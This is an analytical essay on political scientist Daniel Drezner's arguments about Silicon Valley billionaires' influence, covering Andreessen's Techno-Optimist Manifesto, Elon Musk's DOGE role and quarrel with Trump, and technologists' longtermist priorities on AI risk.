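# Daniel Drezner on tech billionaires' political power and AI policy under Trump

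## Drezner on rich men's ideas, from his 2017 book to Andreessen's 2023 manifesto

Daniel W. Drezner is an American political scientist who studies, among other things, how very rich people shape what the public and policymakers believe. He argues that Silicon Valley's wealthiest founders and investors seek political influence through ideas as well as money, and that their money shields their ideas from criticism. He laid the groundwork for this argument in his 2017 book *The Ideas Industry*, then applied it to the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen in 2023 and to Elon Musk in 2025. In December 2025 he contributed to Atal, Taggart and colleagues' *Oligarchic sovereignty*, a set of six scholarly essays on technology billionaires and world order. By then several technology executives had gained real power in Donald Trump's second administration, and they had a stake in its artificial intelligence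 policy.

Drezner teaches international politics at the Fletcher School of Law and Diplomacy at Tufts University, where he is also academic dean. He holds a doctorate in political science and a master's degree in economics from Stanford, and he has worked at the RAND Corporation and the US Treasury. The Fletcher School's *Daniel Drezner* lists his research interests as economic statecraft, American grand strategy, the global political economy and power in world politics. AI is not among them, and he is not a specialist in AI safety, the field concerned with keeping AI systems from doing serious harm. His posts on Andreessen and Musk therefore offer a political scientist's view of the people who own the technology, with no special authority about what it will do. Many readers met him through Spoiler Alerts, his Washington Post column, which the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Daniel W.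 Drezner* mentions, and he now writes a newsletter, Drezner's World. Tufts Now's *Pundits for Hire* (2017) pointed out when the book appeared that he also participates in the industry he describes.

### Thought leaders and their patrons

That industry is what the marketplace of ideas has become. Drezner uses that phrase for the competition among scholars, think tanks, columnists and conference speakers to persuade the public and policymakers. In an excerpt from the book, he distinguishes two kinds of thinker who compete there. A public intellectual is an expert with enough training to comment on a wide range of policy questions, whose most useful work is exposing bad ideas. A thought leader is an "intellectual evangelist" who has one big idea, believes it will change the world and tries to convert people to it.

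In "Triumph of the Thought Leader" (2017), an essay in *The Chronicle of Higher Education* adapted from the book, Drezner borrowed Isaiah Berlin's image of the fox who knows many things and the hedgehog who knows one big thing. His foxes included the economist Paul Krugman and the historian Jill Lepore, and his hedgehogs included Robert Kagan, a hawkish writer on foreign policy, and Naomi Klein, a critic of capitalism, so the label doesn't depend on party. Joyner's (2017) summary of the book gives a longer list of contrasts. One of them, that public intellectuals tend to be pessimists and thought leaders optimists, matters for what came later.

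Drezner meant "thought leader" only partly as an insult. He wrote in the Chronicle essay that a debate dominated by critics goes stale because new ideas have trouble getting in, while one dominated by evangelists never gets rid of bad ideas. He wanted a balance between the two groups, and he thought three forces had destroyed it.

The first is the loss of trust in authority. In the General Social Survey, a long-running poll of Americans, the share with "a great deal" of confidence in education fell from about 50 percent in 1974 to 26 percent in 2012. When people don't trust experts, expertise alone can't settle an argument. This gives outsiders with worthwhile ideas a chance to be heard, but also makes it harder to dismiss those without any.

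The second is political polarisation. Partisan audiences reward thinkers who stay loyal to their side, and such thinkers can build a career without facing a serious opponent. Academics are badly placed to challenge them, because the profession has drifted left. By 2010 American faculties had almost six self-described liberals for every conservative, which gave conservatives an easy reason to ignore all academics.

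Drezner considers the third force, economic inequality, the most important. A century ago the very rich used their fortunes to create university endowments, think tanks and foundations. Their successors set up their own salons and publishing platforms, take an interest in the ideas these produce, and want their giving to have a visible effect. Such patrons have little use for an academic who explains why a new policy probably won't work. Drezner says they like to pay for a thought leader's positive proposal and conviction that it can succeed.

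Patrons have preferences about the content of ideas as well as their style. The New Republic's *The Rise of the Thought Leader* cites the book's finding that 35 percent of wealthy Americans support spending what it takes to ensure good public schools, compared with 87 percent of the general public. If the people who fund ideas differ that much from everyone else, the ideas that thrive will probably differ too. The Nation's *‘Thought Leaders’ and the Plutocrats Who Love Them* quotes Drezner as saying that intellectuals who cater to wealthy patrons will struggle to contradict their belief that they succeeded through merit. He considers the TED talk the perfect product for this audience because it lasts under twenty minutes and nobody else is on stage to challenge the speaker.

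### The founders' survey

Drezner cites a survey of company founders as evidence of what Silicon Valley in particular likes to hear. He reports that the founders saw no inherent conflict between major groups in society, whether workers and corporations, citizens and government, or America and other nations. From that point of view, a social problem is "a piece of faulty code" for a clever person to hack. A founder who thinks this way would not consider that a problem might persist because somebody benefits from it.

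The survey is almost certainly by the journalist Greg Ferenstein, whose 2015 Guardian article, *Silicon Valley's new politics of optimism, radical idealism and bizarre loyalties*, states the finding in nearly the same words. Ferenstein surveyed 129 founders and executives, whom he found through Crunchbase, a database of the technology industry, and 595 members of the American public. He discussed the results at a Brookings Institution event, published as the transcript *Silicon Valley’s Influence on the Democratic Party* (2016). Only 3 percent of the founders identified as Republican. They wanted government to invest in citizens, for example through education and research, but had little enthusiasm for government regulation or labour unions. When he asked a smaller group whether an economy that paid people strictly by their contribution would be equal or very unequal, all of them said very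 unequal, and this didn't trouble them much.

A sample of 129 people who answered a journalist's questions is thin support for a claim about a whole class's worldview, and most startup founders are not the billionaires who fund conferences. Ferenstein later ran a better survey with the political scientists David Broockman and Neil Malhotra. They emailed more than 4,200 founders and chief executives, and more than 600 founders replied, most of them millionaires, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. The Brookings Institution reported that 80 percent put economic growth ahead of equality where the two clashed, which broadly fits Drezner's picture. But the respondents also largely favoured redistribution through higher taxes, according to the Benton Institute's *A deeper look at Silicon Valley's long-term politics*. So the belief that nobody's interests really conflict can't just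 be a cover for keeping one's money, since many of these people seem to have held it sincerely and been willing to pay higher taxes.

The portrait is also out of date. None of the technology chief executives in Ferenstein's first poll on the 2016 presidential race chose Trump, and only 2 percent did in his second. A decade later, Fortune (2026) wrote that the industry's old, counterculture-tinged optimism was fading fast and that the right-wing executives who had risen with Trump were contemptuous of it. Andreessen's 2023 manifesto was optimistic too, but in a harsher way.

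### The Techno-Optimist Manifesto

Andreessen helped create Mosaic, an early graphical web browser, then co-founded Netscape and later the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). He published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* on 16 October 2023, the year before he backed Trump. It is about 5,000 words long and written largely as a creed, with many paragraphs opening "We believe". He uses "techno-optimism" to mean the view that technology and markets drive nearly all human progress and that nobody should slow them down.

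Andreessen argues that everything good follows from growth, which has only three sources: more people, more natural resources and better technology. Because populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources are limited, he says, growth must come from technology. He considers markets the best way to organise a technological economy because prices carry information that no central planner could collect. He cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that innovators capture only about 2 percent of the value they create, and concludes that innovation in a market is "inherently philanthropic", by a ratio of 50 to 1. He also argues that technology raises wages by raising what each worker can produce, and that people will always have work. He rejects a universal basic income because he thinks it would turn people into farmed animals. In this he differs from the founders of 2016, whose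 leading answer to inequality, according to Ferenstein, was cash for everyone.

Andreessen says technology and markets combine to form what he calls, borrowing from the philosopher Nick Land, the techno-capital machine, an upward spiral without end. He uses "accelerationism" to mean deliberately driving that spiral. He was drawing on an existing movement, effective accelerationism, or e/acc, which holds that people should develop AI and other technology as fast as possible. 404 Media noted that Andreessen had "e/acc" in his Twitter handle and that the manifesto links to two of the movement's anonymous leaders. Their accounts come first in his closing list of "patron saints", ahead of Adam Smith.

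AI is central to the manifesto because Andreessen sees intelligence and energy as the two resources that feed the machine. He calls AI a universal problem solver and expects an "intelligence takeoff". He thinks it can prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war, and he describes slowing it down as a form of murder, a claim Drezner answered in 2025. He also expects AI to make workers more productive, which would raise wages and demand without limit. He wants to bring everyone up to the rich world's level of energy consumption and then multiply that by a thousand, using nuclear fission and eventually fusion. He believes the planet could hold 50 billion people. He insists that none of this is utopian or political. Meyer (2023) disputes both claims in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*.

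Andreessen then lists his enemies, which he says are bad ideas and not bad people. He describes a six-decade campaign of demoralisation under names such as "sustainability", "tech ethics", "trust and safety", "risk management" and "existential risk" (the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin). He also lists central planning, monopolies, regulatory capture and the precautionary principle, which tells governments to hold back a technology until they have good evidence that it is safe. Another enemy is the ivory tower, which includes professors such as Drezner, and Andreessen says its credentialed experts never suffer the consequences of their theories.

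Andreessen's manifesto discusses international relations in a single paragraph. He writes that America and its allies should be strong. He argues that the economic, cultural and military strength of liberal democracies depends on technology, and that democracies that fall behind will lose to autocratic rivals.

Andreessen's manifesto fits the description of a thought leader in *The Ideas Industry*. It has one big idea and the evangelism, with Andreessen announcing early on that he has come to bring the good news. He also repeats the survey's central finding when he says there is no conflict between capitalist profits and a welfare state that protects the vulnerable, and no inherent conflict between the techno-capital machine and the natural environment. But the book had not quite described a patron who acts as his own thought leader instead of finding one and paying him. Andreessen had a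 fortune of around $1.8 billion and his own firm's website. According to Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023), he also had the ear of the Senate's Democratic majority leader, Chuck Schumer, who was about to host him at a forum on AI. Axios added that early investors in AI, including Andreessen, stood to gain most from the technology he was promoting.

### Drezner's test

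Drezner replied the same week, in *Regarding "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto"*. He took his method from an exchange five years earlier with Eric Weinstein, a mathematician and commentator. Weinstein belonged to the "Intellectual Dark Web", a loose circle of self-described heretics, and disliked something Drezner had written about it. He asked Drezner to read more of his work before calling him a thought leader. Drezner did, and concluded, "What's true (which is a lot) isn't new and what's new isn't true." By 2023 he thought this described Silicon Valley's thought leaders in general, and he turned it into a procedure of paying close attention, working out which claims are new, and then assessing whether those are true.

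Drezner was uneasy about the mockery of Andreessen's manifesto on his social media feeds, because he thought much of it was correct. He had no objection to the paragraph on American strength, but he thought the idea was old. He guessed that some version of it had appeared in every Foreign Affairs essay on America's direction for a century. He also accepted the description of technology as a lever that lets people make more with less, which is the ordinary idea of productivity growth. But he says Andreessen went on to get a few obvious things wrong. Drezner's list of those errors is behind his newsletter's paywall.

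Other critics conceded much less. James Pethokoukis, who wrote *The Conservative Futurist*, took them on in his Faster, Please! newsletter post *Critics of Marc Andreessen's Techno-Optimist Manifesto fail basic economics*. His best example is a Gizmodo writer who called the manifesto bad libertarian economics and quoted its sentence saying that productivity growth drives wages and new industries. Pethokoukis answers that the sentence is just economics. If a country keeps adding machines or workers without improving its technology, each addition yields less than the one before, so growth that lasts for generations has to come from better technology. He also quotes Krugman, one of Drezner's two model public intellectuals, making the same point.

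Pethokoukis is right about this, but Drezner had already granted the point. Pethokoukis defends the old part of the manifesto and doesn't address whether AI is a universal problem solver or whether "risk management" belongs on a list of enemies. He also retreats a little from Andreessen's position by giving government a big role in funding basic research.

The test keeps a critic from rejecting sound economics because a billionaire has repeated it, but it mostly can't distinguish a bad idea from an unfamiliar one. Its last step is to assess whether the claim is true. For an old claim, a critic can look up what scholars have found. A new claim has little or no such literature, and the test doesn't explain how to judge it without one. The critic may then be tempted to rely on the aphorism and treat newness as a sign of error. That may have been a fair verdict on Weinstein's writings, which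 Drezner had read, but as a rule for judging the next thinker it would be the barrier to new ideas that Drezner warned about in 2017.

Sorting claims into old and new also misses the places where Andreessen starts from a familiar idea and goes beyond it. David Ricardo's two-century-old theory of comparative advantage explains why even someone who is best at everything gains by trading with others. Andreessen says it guarantees high employment at any level of technology. But the theory doesn't predict what people's work will pay, which is most of what matters when machines are very capable. The Nordhaus figure has a similar limit. It describes how innovators and everyone else divide the economic value of an innovation, so it can't show that a given technology does no harm outside the market. Axios made roughly this criticism when it said that Andreessen's view of markets overlooks nonfinancial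 harms.

In Noahpinion's *Thoughts on techno-optimism*, the economist Noah Smith endorses the manifesto overall but uses outside facts to dispute its list of enemies. He answers Andreessen's inclusion of statism by pointing to the government's part in the Covid vaccines, the Human Genome Project and the internet. On monopolies, he replies that the transistor and generative AI both came out of the laboratories of monopoly companies. These objections work because they rest on facts from outside the text, and they would work just as well if Andreessen's claims were a hundred years old. Nobody could test his AI forecasts this way in 2023, because the outcomes weren't known yet.

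Even when the facts are available, someone has to check them, and a case study in Drezner's book undercuts his confidence in critics. It concerns "disruptive innovation", the theory of the Harvard Business School professor Clayton Christensen that companies which upend an industry beat those which improve their products gradually. Drezner argues that Silicon Valley loved the theory because it flattered the bold entrepreneur. In 2014 Lepore, his other model public intellectual, re-examined Christensen's examples and found that Seagate Technology, supposedly a casualty of disruption, had doubled its sales in the year after his study ended. Drezner likens the episode to the bursting of an asset bubble in a market that usually works. The New Republic's reviewer replied that the theory had gone unharmed for nearly two decades and that the richest players rig such markets in their own favour. The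 reviewer's argument is stronger, because the Seagate figures were available all along and the people with the money to pay for a check liked the theory.

Drezner's remedy in 2017 was "more discord and more debate". The manifesto got plenty of both within days, but it did not go away. On 1 January 2026, a16z reran on its own show the podcast episode in which Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) answered listeners' questions about it.

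## Tech money and Elon Musk's role in government, 2024 to 2025

In July 2024, nine months after the manifesto, Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz announced on their podcast that they were backing Donald Trump for president. The next day David Sacks, an investor who later advised Trump on AI, posted a list of 17 Trump supporters, which Fortune (2024) reproduced. Most were technology founders or investors, including Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and Palantir, and the cryptocurrency investors Cameron and Tyler Winklevoss. Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, was also on the list and gave far more money than anyone else on it.

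The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) calculated from campaign filings that Musk spent at least $277 million to help elect Trump and other Republicans. About $238 million of that went through his own super PAC, a group that can spend unlimited sums on an election if it stays formally separate from the candidate. OpenSecrets, which tracks political money, put his total at $291.5 million, according to Newser's *The Top 10 Donors in the 2024 Election*. Andreessen came tenth in OpenSecrets' ranking with $42.4 million. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, classed there as solidly Democratic or liberal, came just ahead of him with $50.7 million.

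In the introduction to her and her colleagues' essays, Atal writes that technology oligarchs donated nearly $400 million to Trump's 2024 campaign. She cites a Guardian article from December 2024, but its headline gives $394.1 million as the amount tech bosses put into the US election as a whole. That total can include money spent against Trump, such as Moskovitz's, and money for congressional candidates. Super PAC spending also isn't a donation to a campaign. The claim about Trump is safer if it rests on Musk, who by either count spent well over $250 million supporting Republicans.

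The industry as a whole did not follow him. In *The Rise of the Techno-Tyrants*, González points out that seven in ten Silicon Valley tech workers did not vote for Trump.

### Why some of them switched

Andreessen explained his choice to the columnist Ross Douthat in January 2025, in The New York Times' *How Democrats Drove Silicon Valley Into Trump’s Arms* (2025). He described an old understanding that he calls "the Deal", in which an entrepreneur got rich, gave the money away, voted Democratic and supported the fashionable causes, and people admired him in return. Andreessen thinks this collapsed in the 2010s, when graduates of the top universities arrived at work believing that capitalism and technology were evil. In remarks that Mind Matters quotes, he described the Biden administration's later treatment of cryptocurrency companies as a rehearsal for what it would do to AI.

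Andreessen and Horowitz met senior White House staff in May 2024. González retells Andreessen's account, in which the staff said that Biden, in a second term, would single out two or three large companies for regulation on national security grounds and was prepared to make AI research secret if necessary. This would have been a disaster for investors who make their money from start-ups. Andreessen says the two of them walked out to the West Wing car park and decided to support Trump.

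This is one side's memory of a private conversation, and Biden's public AI measures were much milder. Andreessen had also published an essay against AI regulation in June 2023, almost a year before the meetings. When he and Horowitz first explained their endorsement, they cited taxes and cryptocurrency as well as AI. The meetings may have settled his decision, but he was already close to making it.

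The political scientist Henry Farrell has a different explanation, which Unpopular Front's *Big Tech's Class War Politics* quotes at length. He thinks two crises happened at about the same time. Democrats lost faith in neoliberalism, the market-friendly politics of the previous decades, and Silicon Valley lost faith in the worldview that had let its founders get along with progressives. Farrell draws on the political economist Mark Blyth's idea that in a crisis people no longer know what their interests are or who their allies are, and somebody with a ready-made set of ideas can tell them.

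In *No Exit Opportunities*, Farrell wrote that several prominent investors had become disenchanted with the government, the East Coast media and even their own employees. He finished the essay before Andreessen's endorsement, as he noted in Programmable Mutter's *What went wrong with the Silicon Valley right*, so he wasn't fitting his account to Andreessen's. His theory also better explains why hardly any founders in Ferenstein's survey identified as Republican, even though rich founders always had a financial reason to vote for lower taxes. Something had to change their idea of who their enemies were. The theory's weakness is that almost any realignment looks like a crisis of ideas afterwards.

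Neither account applies to everyone. McGillis (2026), in *How liberals lost tech*, accepts that Andreessen and Horowitz seem to have left because of Biden, but argues that Thiel's hostility to established institutions is sincere and much older. Thiel was complaining of a "broken generational compact" in January 2020, a year before Biden took office. Silverman (2026), in *One Year Into Trump 2.0*, traces Musk's turn to the right to the Covid years, so an explanation based on AI regulation doesn't fit him either.

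### Who ran DOGE?

After the election, Trump gave Musk a leading role in the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a new body for cutting federal spending and staff. In his March 2025 post *So Is Elon Musk In Charge or What?*, Drezner asked what that role was. He couldn't answer the question, and most of the post presents conflicting evidence.

A White House personnel official said in a court declaration that Musk was a senior adviser with "no actual or formal authority to make government decisions himself". The White House also said somebody else was running DOGE. Trump then told a joint session of Congress that DOGE "is headed by Elon Musk", and lawyers suing DOGE cited the remark. Musk's status as a special government employee limited him to 130 days of work a year, but the White House told Politico that his tenure had no end date. He had also sent federal workers an ultimatum, the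 "five things" email, without first telling senior White House staff, though he said the president had approved it.

The contradictions over Musk's authority peaked in one week. That Wednesday, Musk had lunch with Republican senators, some of whom received his phone number. He offered to set up a direct line that members of Congress could call to get problematic cuts reversed quickly, and made a similar offer to members of a House subcommittee. Drezner compared this to a king granting dispensations to petitioners. Less than a day later, Trump told his cabinet, with Musk in the room, that the secretaries ran their own departments and that Musk could only make recommendations. Drezner suggested that the White House might have been trying to hide Musk's role from judges, or that Trump and Musk might have been improvising.

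Judges needed to know whether Musk was ordering the cuts or only giving advice. Under the US Constitution, people who exercise significant federal power must hold a properly established office, and the Senate must confirm the most senior of them. The Senate had never voted on Musk. He needed no vote if he only gave advice, but if he was ordering the cuts himself, the people who had lost jobs or grants could argue that his orders were unlawful. According to the Politico report that Drezner quotes, judges were frustrated that the government could not tell them who had made the decisions.

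Congress had a similar problem. A senator who wanted to save a programme could phone Musk, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles or a cabinet secretary, and each could say the decision was up to one of the others. A direct phone line would have got some cuts reversed, but as favours to the people who had the number.

Access to computer systems may also have mattered more than official titles. Alina Utrata, who contributed an essay to Atal and colleagues, describes DOGE teams arriving at agencies and demanding access to sensitive computer systems. Employees who refused were put on leave. She cites court documents showing that people affiliated with DOGE could read and alter the Treasury code that controls payments for Medicaid, Social Security and tax refunds. She suggests that Musk may have wanted to switch off programmes he disliked, though this is a guess about his motives. But a person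 who can change the payment system can stop a programme without an official's signature, which would make Trump's instruction to his cabinet hard to enforce.

Voters could not remove Musk, so his opponents targeted Tesla, as Erin Lockwood describes in her essay for the same forum. The "Tesla Takedown" protests, which urged people to boycott Tesla and sell its shares, spread to 250 cities. By early April 2025, Tesla's stock market value had fallen by nearly half from its December peak, and analysts at JPMorgan blamed Musk's divisive role in government. Lockwood cites a Marquette University poll in which 60 percent of respondents viewed Musk unfavourably and 58 percent disapproved of his work at DOGE. In a Data for Progress poll, 62 percent of voters thought the administration should ask him to resign. The administration sided with Musk, and the attorney general said it would treat vandalism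 of Teslas as domestic terrorism.

### The break with Trump

Musk left the government at the end of May 2025. Within days he called Trump's main bill, a large tax and spending package, a "disgusting abomination" and told his more than 200 million followers on X to get Congress to kill it. Drezner published *Are Donald Trump and Elon Musk Breaking Up?* before Trump responded.

Musk publicly complained that the bill would add to the deficit. Drezner reports that Musk had also been venting privately to friends about tariffs, the end of a tax credit for electric cars, Trump's rejection of his choice to run NASA, and Trump's AI initiatives with Musk's competitors. Drezner doesn't name these initiatives. The best known was Stargate, a $500 billion project that Sam Altman of OpenAI, a rival of Musk's company xAI, had launched at the White House in January. Musk's complaint about the AI initiatives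 shows that the technologists around Trump were competing with each other for the government's favour.

Drezner thought Musk could do some damage, because the House had passed the bill by a single vote and fiscal conservatives might welcome political cover for opposing it. He still suspected that Trump had the upper hand, and he gave five reasons.

Drezner first argued that Musk was less popular than Trump, that attacking the president would probably make him even less popular, and that money counts for less than popularity when a big bill is going through Congress. He was right about the bill. The Senate passed it by 51 votes to 50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie, the House followed by 218 to 214, and Trump signed it on 4 July. Six months earlier, Musk's posts had set off a Republican revolt that killed a spending bill, but Trump had not opposed him then. One more Republican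 senator voting no would have defeated the July bill, but Musk couldn't win one over. The polls that Lockwood cites confirm that Musk was unpopular, but each is a single reading, so they can't show how the quarrel affected his popularity.

Drezner also thought Musk had even worse impulse control than Trump, and he took Trump's silence as a sign of relative patience. Musk soon claimed on X that Trump was in the government's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. He later deleted it and admitted that some of his posts had gone too far. Trump lost patience and threatened to cancel Musk's government contracts.

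Much of Musk's wealth depended on federal contracts and subsidies, and on a government that had stopped investigating him. Yet by January 2026, Silverman wrote, Trump had not retaliated. The Pentagon had awarded at least $200 million in contracts for xAI's chatbot Grok, and SpaceX received more than $6 billion in contracts from the US Space Force in 2025, though that total includes the months before the quarrel. Silverman's explanation is that each side needed the other, since the military relies on SpaceX's rockets. The threat to Musk's contracts may still have worked. He talked of founding an America Party to fight Trump's spending but never took it beyond a super PAC, and he kept funding Republicans. He may have done so because he feared for his contracts or simply because he still preferred Republicans.

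Of Drezner's points, the one about Trump's staff held up worst. He expected the advisers and cabinet members whom Musk had alienated to keep criticizing him in private. But Vance and Wiles contacted Musk the day after the quarrel, and Trump phoned him about a week later, according to InternetUA's *Трамп і Маск відновили стосунки після гучного розриву* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of reporting by The Wall Street Journal. Al Bawaba's *The $100 Million peace offering that reunited Trump and Musk* (2026), based on the same reporting, also describes the conservative activist Charlie Kirk's attempt to mediate before his death in September 2025. Trump and Musk spoke again at Kirk's memorial. Trump again put forward Musk's ally Jared Isaacman to run NASA and moved an official who had clashed with Musk to a diplomatic post. In May 2026 Musk joined the president's trip to Beijing.

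The remaining reason was that Trump had already won and no longer needed Musk as he had in 2024. That was true in June 2025 but stopped being true as the midterm elections approached. By October 2026 Trump's ratings were so poor that Democrats led by up to nine points in polls for Congress, as Neal (2026) reported in *Musk’s Jaw-Dropping Secret Scramble to Save Trump Exposed*. Trump had lost the popularity with which he had beaten Musk over the bill, while Musk still had his money. In May 2025 Musk had said of his political spending, "I think I've done enough." Between July and mid-October 2026 he gave more than $276 million, including $158 million to the main super PAC for Republican Senate candidates, as Colvin (2026) reported in *Elon Musk quietly becomes biggest known donor in midterm contests*. That October Trump presented him with the National Medal of Science.

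By the eve of the vote, Musk had given a record amount for a donor who was not on the ballot, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘I’ve done enough’*. His final total was $486 million, nearly $200 million more than he gave in 2024, according to the Bloomberg report quoted in Political Wire's *Elon Musk Gave Record $486 Million to Super PACs* (2026).

Drezner correctly predicted the fight between Trump and Musk but underestimated how much the two men would want to reconcile. Trump got his bill passed and later received Musk's money. Musk kept his contracts, got his choice to run NASA, and was again talking regularly with the president, including about AI, a subject on which he had felt shut out. Drezner seems to have moved on fairly quickly. None of the dozen posts listed in *Drezner's World* from late November to mid-December 2025 has Musk in its title.

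### Starlink and leverage abroad

Drezner's two posts are about Washington, while Lockwood focuses more on what Musk could do to other countries, mainly through Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. While Musk was at DOGE, the US ambassador to the Gambia pressed the head of its communications ministry to license Starlink as the country faced the threat of aid cuts. Lesotho assured Washington that it would grant a licence in exchange for goodwill. Both countries were on an internal administration list of proposed embassy closures. India, Somalia and Vietnam offered assurances about licences in the hope of better trade deals, although Musk had no direct control over tariffs.

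Lockwood argues that Musk doesn't need a government post to intervene in foreign affairs. She points to autumn 2022, when he cut off the Ukrainian military's access to Starlink. Pentagon officials found that they couldn't hold him in breach of contract, and an under secretary of defence had to phone him. She adds that much of the harm from his time at DOGE can't be repaired, and cites an estimate that the cuts to foreign aid will cause 14 million deaths over five years.

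This supports part of her claim. Musk controls the satellites whether or not he has an office in the White House. But the pressure on the Gambia depended on an American ambassador and an American aid budget, which Musk could count on only while Trump was willing to lend them. The licences he won this way may keep earning money for SpaceX, and the aid cuts may keep killing people, but neither gives him a new threat to make. Governments can also refuse him. Cameroon, Namibia and South Africa all restricted Starlink in 2024. Lockwood herself says that Musk's exposure to the president's whims shows the limits of concentrating political power in one business leader, which is close to what Drezner thought.

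Her essay therefore doesn't undermine his judgment about the summer of 2025, since Starlink couldn't help Musk find another senator to vote against the bill. It does weaken his point about contracts. Drezner wrote as if Musk depended on the government much more than it depended on him, but in 2022 officials had to telephone Musk because they had no other leverage over him. Cancelling SpaceX's contracts in June 2025 would have put Trump's own military and space programmes at risk, which is probably the main reason he never did it.

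## Drezner's 2025 essay on why technologists want control of the long term

"The winner's intellectual curse" is the last of the six essays in Atal and colleagues' forum. Drezner wrote it in response to Maha Rafi Atal of the University of Glasgow, who opens the forum by arguing that technology oligarchs want to be sovereigns. She uses sovereignty to mean the authority to govern other people without outside interference, and she thinks these men want it over actual land.

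Her first example is a 2021 proposal by Nevada's governor to let any technology company that bought at least 78 square miles of land and invested $1 billion set up a local government, with its own taxes, school districts and courts. The plan came from a cryptocurrency millionaire, Jeffrey Berns, and the governor dropped it after an outcry. Musk planned a company town around SpaceX's operations in Texas, called Starbase, which would appoint its own environmental regulators. The entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan coined the term "network-state" for a more ambitious version that would eventually win diplomatic recognition from existing countries. Dryden Brown, who founded one such project, went to Greenland to try to buy it and found that the Greenlanders "do not want to be bought".

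Atal thinks the backers of these schemes, which look like attempts to escape the state, want to take it over, because a landowner needs a government's help to turn property into territory. Technology founders are well placed to try. Many hold a special class of shares that keeps them in control of their companies, so they can pursue political aims even when these cost the company money.

Drezner agrees with her but thinks she may have understated the problem. He argues that technologists also want sovereignty over time, meaning control of the state's long-term policies, because they believe they alone plan far enough ahead to save humanity from extinction.

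### From long lives to long-term plans

Drezner first compares how long states and companies stay at the top of their rankings. None of the ten most valuable companies of 1980, and only one of the top ten of 2000, was still in the top ten in 2025. For countries ranked by GDP, the value of an economy's annual output, he reports an 80 percent overlap between 1980 and 2025 and a 100 percent overlap between 2000 and 2025. Because states last, they can plan ahead. He mentions sovereign wealth funds, which invest a government's savings and can take risks that pay off only after many years.

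The company figures are accurate. His source, InvestmentNews' *Only one of the world's biggest firms of 2000 ...* (2023), compares 2000 with 2023, when Microsoft was the only one of the 2000 firms still among the biggest. That was still true at the end of 2025.

The second country figure is wrong. At market exchange rates, eight of the ten largest economies of 2000 were still in the top ten in 2025, and India and Russia had replaced Canada and Mexico. A World Bank ranking that Searchlight (2005) printed has India twelfth in 2003 and tenth in 2004. Adjusting both lists for price differences between countries raises the overlap to nine. The lists match fully only if one adjusts the 2000 list but not the 2025 list, which may explain the mistake.

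The error does little harm to the argument because eight out of ten is still much better than one out of ten. The Soviet Union is a bigger problem, since Drezner's 80 percent for 1980 is right only if Russia counts as its continuation. The Soviet state had the world's second-largest economy in 1980 and collapsed in 1991, while IBM, the most valuable company of 1980, is still in business. Governments also change within states that last, and Atal points out in her conclusion that antitrust enforcement and similar measures last only as long as the administration behind them. A founder with a controlling stake does not face elections, which supports Drezner's argument better than the rankings do.

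Drezner next argues that technologists expect to be around for a long time. Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Larry Page of Google, Thiel and Altman have all put money into "biohacking", research into extending life or even defeating death. Drezner says it doesn't matter whether the research works, because people act on what they expect. Scholars of international relations use the phrase "shadow of the future" for how much an actor's expectations about later years affect what it does now. As an invented example, suppose a project will pay $100 million in fifty years. An investor who discounts the future by 5 percent a year would pay about $9 million for it today, while one who discounts it by 1 percent would pay about $61 million, so the patient investor will end up owning most of the projects that take fifty years.

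Drezner regards such a long horizon as a source of power in itself. He had already argued in *Power and International Relations* (Drezner 2021) that most scholars build hidden assumptions about time into their accounts of power. But patience is of little use to somebody without the money to wait, so it probably adds to the power of money more than it creates power of its own. His clearest example is an expensive one, since Bezos and Musk both fund space companies and talk about colonising other planets. Drezner considers the obstacles to colonisation insurmountable for the rest of this century.

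Drezner worries that people who think in centuries can dismiss the harm their technology does now by pointing to its later benefits. They also expect money to protect them from extreme weather and medicine to protect them from old age, so they have less reason than others to fear the next few decades.

Three days after the forum appeared, Drezner (2025) presented the essay to his newsletter readers in *On Monsters, Men, and Time Horizons* through Guillermo del Toro's film *Frankenstein*. He thought the creature was easy to compare with generative AI, but he saw a deeper likeness in Victor Frankenstein's wish to stop death, which he called biohacking.

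Drezner also treats the wish to live forever and longtermism as parts of one outlook, but he doesn't show that one leads to the other. Longtermism is the view that the interests of future generations should weigh heavily in decisions made now. A person can hold it while expecting a normal lifespan, whereas someone who wants to live forever is planning for himself. No name appears on both Drezner's list of biohackers and his list of people who fund research on human extinction, although some people belong on both, such as Thiel, who gave money to early research on AI risk.

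Drezner also offers more evidence that technologists think about the distant future than that they control any government's plans for it. Musk got an ally appointed to run NASA, which would have been a better example of such control than those in the essay.

### Why AI ranks above climate change

The funders on Drezner's second list are Musk, Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype, and Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Musk and Moskovitz helped pay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in 2024. Tallinn co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. He, Musk and Buterin also supported the Future of Life Institute in the United States. All three organisations were set up to study existential risks.

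Drezner objects that such centres prioritise unlikely disasters that would kill everyone over likelier ones that would leave survivors. He says many of them therefore put AI ahead of climate change. Even if climate change cut the population by 75 percent over a century, he writes, longtermists would consider the loss tiny compared with the number of people who might live later.

Some invented numbers illustrate this. Suppose AI has a 1 percent chance of killing all 8 billion people alive, and climate change has a 50 percent chance of killing 6 billion of them. The expected loss from each is its probability multiplied by the number of people it would kill. Now suppose a trillion more people will be born if humanity survives.

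| Invented risk | Expected loss, living people only | Expected loss, with a trillion future people |
|---|---|---|
| AI: 1% chance of extinction | 80 million | 10.08 billion |
| Climate: 50% chance of losing 6 billion | 3 billion | 3 billion |

If only people alive today count, climate change is about 38 times worse than AI. If future people count too, AI is more than three times worse than climate change, because extinction would prevent all their births, while survivors of a climate disaster could still have descendants.

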